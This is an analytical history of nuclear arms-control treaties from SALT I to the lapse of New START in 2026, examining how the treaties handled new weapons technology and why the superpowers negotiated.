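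Kieninger goes too far when he writes that SALT I spurred the arms race. When Nixon signed the agreement, the American MIRV programme had been running for seven years, and the American launcher force had stopped growing five years earlier without any treaty. The Soviet MIRV programme was also under way. Both countries were already moving into what Smith called the permitted channels. The freeze did not start that move, but it failed to block it and made its consequences worse by fixing the number of silos.

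The freeze also brought some benefits. The Soviet launcher force had grown rapidly since 1962, but it levelled off close to the agreed limit, at 2,388 in 1980 by Norris and Cochran's count. Another five years at 200 to 300 missiles a year would have added 1,000 to 1,500 if none had replaced older ones, and each new missile could have carried several warheads. The Soviet Union might have stopped adding launchers anyway, as the United States had. But Washington had no launcher programme to cancel in return, so it gave up very little to secure the limit.

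The promises about satellites mattered too, because without them either side could have started to camouflage its silos. The agreement also gave both governments a standing commission where they could ask about activity they did not understand. The CIA's representative had pressed for one in July 1969, as a place to "blow the whistle on suspicious events".

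## How did treaties provide for weapons that did not yet exist?

Most of the Interim Agreement consisted of fixed limits, which are ceilings or lists set at signing that do not adjust as technology changes. The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day, also had fixed limits, but its drafters tried to deal with missile defences that did not yet exist by adding revision clauses, which let the parties reinterpret, amend or replace limits when circumstances change. Later treaties relied more on counting formulas and on bans of whole classes of missile. New weapons created problems for nearly all of these provisions but seldom ended one. Agreements more often ended because a government no longer wanted the limit.

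### Missile defences based on "other physical principles"

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

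The negotiators also planned for lasers or similar technology that might one day replace interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), covered systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If either country created such a system, the two sides would discuss specific limits and adopt them as an amendment. Neither could deploy the system until they had done so.

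The default rule for new weapons mattered more than the promise to discuss them. The Interim Agreement left a country free to deploy a weapon that the text did not mention, whereas Agreed Statement D required the other side's consent.

The discussions would take place in the Standing Consultative Commission, the permanent US-Soviet body that also handled complaints under the Interim Agreement. Its duties included considering "possible changes in the strategic situation". The treaty also required the two governments to review it every five years. At the first review, in autumn 1977, they agreed that it needed no amendment. Smith's five-year deadline for a fuller agreement on offensive weapons passed that autumn, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

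The Standing Consultative Commission was most useful on small ambiguities. The treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence missiles and radars "in an ABM mode", but did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation offered its own definition, which covered, for example, flying a missile against a target that followed the path of a strategic warhead. The commission later wrote agreed rules, under which a radar did not break the ban merely because a strategic missile crossed its field of view while the radar was operating normally.

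According to the American commentary published with the treaty, every Soviet activity that Washington questioned in the commission either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation. But in 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which another agreed statement permitted, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Such radars were already familiar in 1972, so the long dispute cannot be blamed on unforeseen technology.

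### Could Reagan test what he could not deploy?

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative included research on lasers and other weapons that might destroy missiles from orbit. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty authorised the development and testing of systems using new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed". Reagan's administration and earlier ones had told Congress otherwise.

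The dispute was about how Agreed Statement D related to the treaty's articles. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. If that list only described the technology of 1972, a laser in orbit was also a space-based ABM system, and Article V banned testing it. Agreed Statement D would then only add a rule for lasers at fixed sites on land, which Article V did not cover. But if the list was the complete definition, Article V applied only to the listed kinds of component. Agreed Statement D would then be the only rule for lasers, and its reference to systems being "created" seemed to imply that countries could develop and test them. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described the question as whether the statement could be read alone or only in the context of the treaty.

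Contemporaries called the permissive reading "broad" and the restrictive one "narrow". Under the permissive reading, the treaty oddly barred both sides from testing an ordinary rocket interceptor in space but let them test a space laser that might work much better. Yet the reading was not absurd. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, called the legal question "ambiguous" in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memo he wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. He wrote that the negotiating record showed the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviet Union had resisted and accepted only a limit on deployment. By 1985 the United States wanted the looser limits and the Soviet Union the stricter ones.

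Nitze advised against using the new reading. The administration planned to spend $26 billion on research and testing over five years, and the restrictive reading allowed all of that work. Reading single sentences of the treaty in isolation would also weaken the American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the Soviets defended the radar in the same way.

McFarlane's statement brought protests from Moscow, several NATO allies and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* recounts that Secretary of State George Shultz then announced a compromise, under which the United States considered the permissive reading fully justified but would keep to the restrictive one. In 1987 the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, produced a study defending the permissive reading. Senator Sam Nunn,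 who chaired the Armed Services Committee, rejected it, citing what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* mentions a third reading, under which even deployment would have been legal.

The phrase "other physical principles" was also ambiguous. In a memo that the State Department later published, an official laid out what the Pentagon would have to show to justify one interceptor experiment, Delta 181. The missile had to count as an ABM interceptor, because the treaty forbade giving other missiles that ability. But its guidance also had to count as a new physical principle, because it homed in on infrared and ultraviolet light instead of using radar. If a new sensor was enough to qualify, almost any improved interceptor could fall outside Article V.

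In July 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the restrictive reading. Neither side had deployed a laser defence in the two decades since Agreed Statement D was adopted, but it is hard to say how much the statement contributed to this. Congress was reluctant to fund tests that the restrictive reading prohibited, and orbital lasers were so far from ready that the statement never had to prevent the deployment of a working weapon.

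### Shorter-range missiles and the withdrawal of 2002

Theatre defences, which protect troops and cities against shorter-range missiles, posed a more practical problem. The treaty did not limit them, but a very good one might also stop some strategic warheads. A Clinton administration fact sheet, *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*, describes the government's plan at the end of 1993. The administration dropped its predecessor's proposals for five or six defended sites and hundreds more interceptors, and instead asked the Standing Consultative Commission to draw a line between theatre and strategic defences.

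Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the main terms in March 1997. They drew the line by limiting the target missiles used in tests to speeds of 5 kilometres a second and ranges of 3,500 kilometres, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). An ICBM warhead arrives at around 7 kilometres a second. They also banned space-based theatre interceptors and components based on "other physical principles" that could replace them. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the resulting documents that September, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*.

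After about four years, the treaty's revision process had produced agreements that addressed a change in technology. But Clinton never submitted them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty altogether, and the agreements never took effect.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV of the ABM Treaty required, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. Bush argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against states such as North Korea. His first interceptors were rockets in silos, mostly in Alaska, far from both the capital and the ICBM fields, the only areas where the treaty allowed deployment. The treaty's articles therefore banned them, even without Agreed Statement D. The spread of missile technology to new countries gave Bush a reason to leave, but the treaty was clear about the weapon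 he wanted to build, and he rejected the ban.

### SALT II tries to control quality

SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), went much further than the Interim Agreement in trying to control how missiles could improve. It capped the warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the largest number flown in tests by 1 May 1979. The limit for the biggest Soviet missile, the RS-20, known in the West as the SS-18, was ten. New ICBMs could carry no more than ten warheads, and submarine missiles no more than fourteen.

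The drafters anticipated ways around these numbers. The part of a MIRVed missile that releases the warheads manoeuvres before each release, so a country could test a missile with ten warheads but practise fourteen release manoeuvres, preparing it to carry fourteen. The treaty therefore capped the manoeuvres as well as the warheads. It also forbade putting lighter warheads on existing multiple-warhead ICBMs, which would have made room for more.

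Some of the treaty's definitions were open-ended. A future aircraft would count as a heavy bomber if it could do the job "in a manner similar or superior" to the bombers on the list, and the commission would agree on the criteria. The treaty also tightened the Interim Agreement's loose rule on silos, cutting the permitted growth in volume from about 50 percent to 32 percent. A silo grows by 32 percent if its diameter increases by 15 percent and its depth stays the same.

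The resulting ceiling on warheads was high. Each side could have 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, at most 820 of them for ICBMs. With ten warheads on each of 820 ICBMs and fourteen on each of 380 submarine missiles, a country could have 13,520 warheads. But only 8,200 of those would have been on ICBMs, far below the 14,000 in the worst American projections of the Soviet ICBM force for the mid-1980s.

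Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, complained that SALT II limited launchers and not warheads, and that Soviet missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since 1979. The increase was real, but he left out the treaty's caps on warheads per missile. By his own account, the Soviet force had grown to within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 limits, so Moscow was building up to what the treaty allowed.

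### When is a missile new?

SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a newspaper article in the CIA's files, the Carter administration had first proposed banning new types entirely, but the Soviet Union refused. The negotiators then had to distinguish a new missile from an improved old one. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of fuel from the old model, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight differed by more than 5 percent.

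The Soviet SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead, tested the limit of one new type. Moscow had already named the SS-24 as its new type, and it described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a 1960s missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact--Weinberger* reports that Nitze told reporters the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13". The Soviet news agency Tass denied that a second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

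The 5 percent limit was hard to verify because only the Soviet Union could measure its missiles directly. American analysts had to estimate their weights, partly from telemetry, the data a missile radios back to its makers during a test. If an estimate could be wrong by 10 percent either way, analysts could not reliably detect a change of 6 percent. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only when encryption would impede verification, so the two sides could also disagree about which data verification required. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that rule too.

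SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The United States continued to observe its limits after that date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base American forces on SALT limits, citing the SS-25 among other complaints. Later that year the United States exceeded the limit by equipping its 131st B-52 bomber for cruise missiles without dismantling anything in return.

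Cruise missiles launched from land or sea were too contentious for the main treaty, so the negotiators put them in a short protocol, printed with the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The protocol barred both sides from deploying such missiles with a range above 600 kilometres until the end of 1981, but let them go on testing single-warhead models. In December 1979 NATO decided to base American ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe from 1983, two years after the protocol would have lapsed, so the ban would not have delayed their deployment. A short expiry date suits a technology that both sides expect to reach agreement on soon. In this case it let the United States finish developing the weapon first.

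### START I counts what a missile could carry

By 1991 both sides had accepted far more inspection, which made better counting rules possible. START I allowed each side 6,000 "accountable" warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile and listed it in a memorandum. A new type was counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it.

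A country might get around this rule by testing a large missile with a single small warhead and adding more later. START I therefore set a minimum warhead count for some new types, including those with one warhead. The parties took 40 percent of the missile's throw weight, divided it by the weight of its lightest warhead and rounded down. For a new missile that could lift 4,000 kilograms and was tested with one 300-kilogram warhead, the calculation was 1,600 ÷ 300, or about 5.3, so the missile counted as carrying at least five warheads. If the front of the missile had a fundamentally new design, the parties had to agree in a joint commission whether to apply the formula.

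The SS-25 had exposed the weakness of depending entirely on estimates of the other side's missiles, and the data exchanges addressed it. The two governments gave each other the dimensions and weights of their missiles, updated their lists every six months, opened bases to inspectors and handed over telemetry recordings. With few exceptions, they could not encrypt telemetry.

Some of the counting rules remained deliberately artificial. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried, because bombers are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack. START I's 15-year term was a bigger weakness. The treaty expired on 5 December 2009, and its successor, New START, came into force only on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). In the gap, Russia began deploying the RS-24, a multiple-warhead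 relative of the Topol-M. START I had counted the Topol-M as a single-warhead missile.

### Banning a whole class

The INF Treaty of 1987 avoided most arguments about improvement because it banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, however accurate they were. Article VI, published by the Los Angeles Times (1987), forbade either side to "produce or flight test any intermediate-range missiles". Inspectors did not have to count warheads, because a single missile was a violation. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed about 2,700 missiles.

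The ban's weak points were its scope and its definitions. It did not cover the same missiles on ships or aircraft. Russia later argued that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile because they were unmanned, flew on wings and delivered weapons. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return after a flight, a distinction the drafters had not needed to make in 1987.

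The most serious dispute concerned the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The United States first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant the missile for ships or aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of the banned range. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

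The INF Treaty's ban had no expiry date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. The treaty's commission discussed Russia's 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile two weeks later. The 9M729 belonged to a class the treaty already banned, ground-launched cruise missiles, so it was not a new kind of weapon. A testing exemption and the loss of inspections made a violation easier to hide, but Russia still chose to build the missile. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined, had many missiles of the banned class.

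START II, signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. An attacker using single-warhead missiles would again have used up more missiles than it destroyed. The ban would have removed most of the danger that SALT I had not addressed, and by then inspectors could have verified compliance.

START II never came into force. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament did not do so until 2000. According to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the parliament then made the treaty's entry into force depend on American ratification of the 1997 missile defence agreements. The Senate never voted on those, and Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The treaty did not fail because a new missile fell outside its terms. The United States later put single warheads on all its Minuteman missiles anyway,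 while Russia continued to build MIRVed ones.

### New START and "new kinds" of arms

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 74 percent below START I's limit of 6,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile and let inspectors check a sample, but it counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it carried.

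Article V also contained a revision clause. If one party believed that "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging", it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The clause was much weaker than Agreed Statement D because the other party had to discuss its weapon but could deploy it without waiting for an agreement.

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several weapons to which the clause might apply. Avangard is a glider that is launched on an ICBM and then steers through the upper atmosphere. It caused little difficulty because the ICBM was already subject to the treaty, and Russia showed the system to American inspectors in 2019. Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, were harder cases because neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber. American officials wanted to discuss them as new kinds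 of arms, but Russia maintained that the treaty did not apply to them. The commission never resolved the question, though it did reach agreements on routine matters, such as how much telemetry to share. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010) lists these agreements.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its term ran out, not because of these weapons. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments had used it in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides observe the main limits for another year. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association.

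### What has replaced New START?

By late October 2026, no agreement had replaced New START. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. But *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the United States and Russia as having no arms control treaties, tacit understandings or talks on new agreements, for the first time since the 1970s. Even if the deal existed, its six months would have run out in August.

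Some older agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remain, including one from 1971, but they do not limit arsenals. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

The governments disagreed even about who should take part. Washington wanted China included, while Moscow insisted on taking British and French weapons into account. On 19 October, President Donald Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping at a possible meeting in November, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Peskov was still calling for urgent talks the next day.

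### Battleships, cruisers and the escalator

Arms races had shifted to weapons that treaties left uncapped before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies soon made the maximum size their standard for new cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 then capped cruisers for Britain, the United States and Japan.

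This buildup of cruisers looks a lot like the move from launchers to MIRVs, except that extra cruisers did not enable any power to destroy a rival's battle fleet in a single strike. The naval powers had also agreed, in Article XXI of the 1922 treaty, to hold a conference after eight years to consider amendments in light of "possible technical and scientific developments".

Japan left the next round of talks in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new London treaty without it and included what became known as the escalator clause. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the 1922 signatories failed to accept it by April 1937. The parties could also exceed the 35,000-ton limit if an outside power did. Japan refused the 14-inch limit, so the higher one took effect. In 1938, suspecting that Japan was building larger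 ships, the three governments raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Japan had in fact begun the Yamato, which was well over 60,000 tons.

The escalator clause did not restrain Japan, and war soon made the treaty irrelevant. But it let the members respond in steps while keeping some limits among themselves. None of the American-Soviet strategic treaties had such a clause. When Reagan wanted to answer the SS-25 with what he called "appropriate and proportionate responses", SALT II gave him no agreed way to do so.

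### Technology or politics?

A treaty provision fails for technical reasons when it does not make clear how to treat a new weapon, or when the other side cannot check how it has been applied. It fails for political reasons when its application is clear but a government no longer accepts it. The 5 percent rule failed mainly for technical reasons, as did New START's handling of Poseidon, although Russia could have agreed to count the torpedo. The ABM Treaty, START II and New START ended for political reasons. The 1985 dispute had both causes, because the drafting was ambiguous but the administration went looking for the ambiguity.

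| Device | Change it handled | What defeated it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | More warheads on missiles of a known type | Missile data that outsiders could not measure (SALT II); weapons outside the listed categories (New START) | Technology |
| Class ban | Better missiles within the banned class | A testing exemption and lapsed inspections, followed by a decision to build the 9M729 (INF) | Politics, with technical help |
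| Consent before deployment | Lasers and other new defences, though none was ready | Disagreement over testing in 1985; American withdrawal in 2002 | Politics |
| Joint commission | Ambiguous tests; the line between theatre and strategic defences | Governments that would not ratify or accept a solution | Politics |
| Expiry date | Limits that both sides expected to replace soon | No successor ready on time (START I, New START) | Politics |
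| Withdrawal clause | New threats from countries outside the treaty | It offered only a complete exit, which ended the limits as well (ABM, INF) | Politics |
| Escalator clause | Larger ships built by a country outside the treaty | Japan's refusal to join, then war | Politics |

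## Why did the superpowers negotiate, and which side gained?

Most of the treaties ended because a government stopped wanting the limits, so it matters why the governments had wanted them. Historians have offered several explanations: both powers may have wanted to make a first strike pointless, each may have wanted to limit the weapons in which the other was stronger, or they may have worked together to stop other countries from disturbing a world the two dominated. The last explanation fits the treaties of the 1960s best. For the 1980s, American records mostly point to a search for advantage, and on paper START I strongly favored the United States.

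### Why the talks began when they did

President Johnson proposed limits on missile defences in the mid-1960s, largely because of cost. He was already paying for the Vietnam War and the Great Society, his programme of domestic reform. But as Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States limited its defences alone. A treaty would let him save the money while limiting Soviet defences too.

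Moscow was not interested in limiting missile defences at first, as Kosygin made clear to McNamara in June 1967. Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, writes that it took time to convince the Soviets that McNamara was right about defences, but that they never changed their minds afterwards. Soviet engineers seem to have helped convince them. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, by October 1967 a scientific committee had judged Avrora, a planned national missile defence, infeasible. After the first round of SALT in 1969, Moscow decided it had no prospect of a successful large-scale defence. It could then give up a defence it couldn't build in return for limits on an American one that might turn out better.

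The Soviet Union also had little reason to accept a freeze while it was far behind, because a freeze would have kept it there. By 1969 it had nearly caught up in launchers. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Soviet leaders now wanted to turn their growing power into prestige. Nixon, worried by this growth, wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and were still building, and Congress was unwilling to pay for an American response.

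In Sokov's account, an overstretched United States wanted to cut back just when the Soviet Union wanted recognition for what it had gained. Those conditions didn't last, and détente, the easing of tension that came with them, was over by the end of the 1970s. The arms talks continued after that. The Soviet Union walked out in December 1983, but the talks resumed in March 1985.

### Stability or advantage?

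Gerard Smith opened the American side of SALT with a message that limits were "in the mutual interests" of both countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded*. Schelling thought the 1972 agreements served those interests because neither side could disarm the other or shield itself from retaliation. But in an essay published in the winter of 1985, which Cameron discusses, Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks". In his view, the negotiators had argued over numbers while the real danger came from improvements in accuracy, readiness and speed.

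They had also never agreed on what stability required. American strategists regarded missile submarines as the ideal stabilising weapon. Sokov points out that submarines suited the United States, which had easy access to two oceans, better than the Soviet Union, whose only fairly open route to deep water was from a remote and expensive base in Kamchatka.

Maurer argues that many American officials sought military advantage rather than stability. He traces approaches to arms control to beliefs about what causes wars. People who blame dangerous weapons favour cooperative arms control, which limits weapons on both sides. People who blame arms makers and their political allies tend to want disarmament. Those who blame dangerous governments favour competitive arms control, which aims to weaken such governments by negotiating limits on their strengths while leaving one's own strengths free. Supporters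 of this approach may sincerely believe that American superiority keeps the peace.

In a later book, *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), Maurer argues that a central purpose of SALT was to channel the competition towards American strengths. He recommends the same approach today. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, summarises his advice in *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*. His first rule is that Washington should avoid limiting military technologies in which it has a decisive advantage.

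Laird and his deputy at the Pentagon, David Packard, followed roughly this rule on missile defence. They thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

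Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the remaining sites, so they began to support a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States. In 1970 the Senate seemed willing to fund more, and they regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, with Soviet defences still confined to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought Moscow would accept only equality.

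This is good evidence of what Laird and Packard wanted, but they didn't get it. The ABM Treaty allowed both sides the same number of sites. Its Pentagon supporters settled for the right to continue research and some testing, and for a withdrawal clause that the Soviet delegation considered unnecessary. Smith and Laird could both support the treaty because it gave Smith limits immediately, while Laird hoped to escape them when Congress was more generous.

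The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that the treaty changed much. In a 2023 interview with Schneider, *Lawrence Freedman on Strategy*, he said that both sides had already realised that missiles could overwhelm any defence, and that SALT merely confirmed it. Arms Control Wonk's *SALT I, Fifty Years On*, which is sympathetic to arms control, also says the treaty "mandated reality". But Laird and Packard had not accepted that reality in 1971. Without a treaty, they would probably have kept asking Congress to fund missile defences and might have got some of the money, even if the defences could not have protected the country.

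### What START I did to each side's forces

Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* extends the competitive argument to the 1980s. Reagan's officials took up the language of strategic stability in 1982, when a popular movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons. Haig, by then secretary of state, told Reagan that a dramatic proposal would put him "on the side of the Angels".

The officials applied the idea to each type of weapon separately. They called a large missile in a silo destabilising because it could destroy other silos and was itself easy to destroy. Submarine missiles were hard to find, so the officials called them stabilising, although the new American ones would also be accurate enough to hit silos. Cameron compares the two governments' positions in 1985 with the treaty they signed in 1991.

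| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of cutting missiles | No new limits |
| Heavy ICBMs | Special restrictions | No special restrictions | Cut by half |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban above 600 km | High ceiling outside the treaty, with no verification |
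| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban above 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting |
| Mobile ICBMs | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with restrictions on where they could go |

An equal limit could affect the two countries very differently because they divided their warheads differently between missiles and other weapons. In 1980, the Soviet Union had about 95 percent of its strategic warheads on missiles, mostly on land, while the United States had 74 percent on missiles, mostly at sea. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. With the 1980 proportions, a Soviet force of 6,000 warheads would have had 5,700 on missiles, 800 over the limit, while an American force of the same size would have had 4,440, which was within it.

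A further limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs affected only the Soviet Union, because the United States had no such missiles by then. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

The counting rules helped the United States too. Each of its first 150 bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, but a B-52 could carry twenty. A Soviet analysis concluded that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads under the treaty, against 7,380 for the Soviet Union. American officials expected a wider gap, of about 9,500 to 7,000.

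American objections to Soviet mobile ICBMs are especially hard to explain if the United States was simply pursuing stability. American officials admitted privately that mobile missiles were "potentially much more survivable than fixed ICBMs". They objected to the Soviet ones partly because the United States had no effective way to target them.

Cameron is convincing about American motives, but he goes a little far in calling the outcome a triumph for the American idea of stability. Moscow kept its mobile missiles, which were very important to its second-strike capability. Some experts in the Soviet foreign ministry already wanted to rely less on vulnerable silos and supported concessions that would help them do so. Soviet negotiators also sought an advantage by proposing a ban on long-range cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead.

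Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was. He complained to Secretary of State James Baker that "American concessions are just sunflower seeds". But he saw no value in a small lead when either country could destroy the other, and he told the Politburo in 1987 that counting rifles would get in the way of building socialism. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and by 1991 he was hoping for Western aid.

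Gorbachev gave up little of military value if he was right about the warheads, but a good deal if accurate American weapons could one day have disarmed the Soviet Union. The country collapsed within five months of the signing, so the question was never settled.

### Keeping a world of two powers

In his earlier essay, Cameron pays more attention to dangers that both governments wanted to contain, including a West Germany with nuclear weapons. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought Moscow might treat a West German bomb as a reason for war. The 1963 test ban made it much harder for any new country to develop nuclear weapons. It also rested on an unwritten bargain that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States agreed to keep a large force in West Germany.

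China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, showed that even a very poor country could build the bomb. McNamara thought that as many as eight more countries might soon do so, among them India, Japan and Sweden. By late 1966 both superpowers had made concessions to get a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington quietly dropped its plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews. Moscow stopped pressing for a ban on existing arrangements for NATO allies to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, though India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign.

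The evidence is strong for these two treaties, because each superpower made concessions to the other over what third countries could do. It is weaker for SALT, where Cameron relies more on domestic problems. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress in Vietnam or with China, so he sped up the arms talks to show progress on his promises of peace.

Concern for allies also helps explain why Washington signed arms limits but kept improving its weapons. NATO governments had to believe that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. Nixon himself doubted that it would, remarking shortly before he signed SALT I that "No president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn." But an American technological lead looked reassuring to allies, and an ally that felt safe had less reason to build its own bomb. The new weapons that Schelling considered destabilising may therefore have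 helped limit the number of nuclear powers.

### What the Senate wanted

SALT I left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had given away too much, and Congress approved the agreement with an amendment calling for equal numbers in any later treaty.

The demand for equality made bargaining harder. Oyos, in a history of President Jimmy Carter's arms policy, explains that the Soviets wanted extra weapons to make up for British, French and Chinese forces and for American aircraft based near their borders. After the amendment, a president could hardly agree to that. He also could not easily accept a lower American total in exchange for something more useful, such as fewer Soviet MIRVs.

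Negotiators can most easily agree on equal ceilings by setting them so high that neither side has to cut much. In *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, Doty (1975) was disappointed with the Vladivostok framework, though he thought it removed some obstacles to a better agreement. *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021), by the former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg, quotes Doty's observation that the ceilings were high enough to postpone many of the problems that lower ones would have forced the two sides to solve.

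In March 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts. He announced his proposals publicly before the Soviets had seen them, and Moscow, suspecting propaganda, rejected them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 looked much like the deal he had inherited from Ford.

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. Critics, including Nitze, said SALT II left Moscow too much room to improve its missiles. They also feared that Soviet leaders would use even an appearance of superiority to make the United States back down in a crisis. American recognition of China in December 1978 had also annoyed Moscow and delayed the signing by three or four months. According to Oyos, the vote was too close to call when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter then withdrew the treaty from consideration.

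Presidents often won support for limits by promising new weapons. The Nixon and Carter administrations told senators that their agreements would benefit American security only if Congress also funded modernisation, and the Obama administration committed to modernisation to get New START approved. In the 1980s Reagan did the reverse, winning money for the MX, a new ICBM with multiple warheads, partly by presenting it as part of a plan for arms control.

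### Was arms control oversold?

Trachtenberg argues that it was. Supporters of the ABM Treaty had predicted that Moscow would slow its missile programme once it no longer had to overcome American defences. Instead, Soviet strategic weapons rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. This criticism of the prediction is fair. But American strategic warheads also rose by more than half over those years, even though the only Soviet missile defence was around Moscow. Both governments seem to have been willing to add warheads even when the other had no large missile defence.

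*Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026) presents remarks by former officials and other sceptics at a 2025 symposium. Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, cited the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", because enemies won't accept limits that matter and countries on good terms don't need them.

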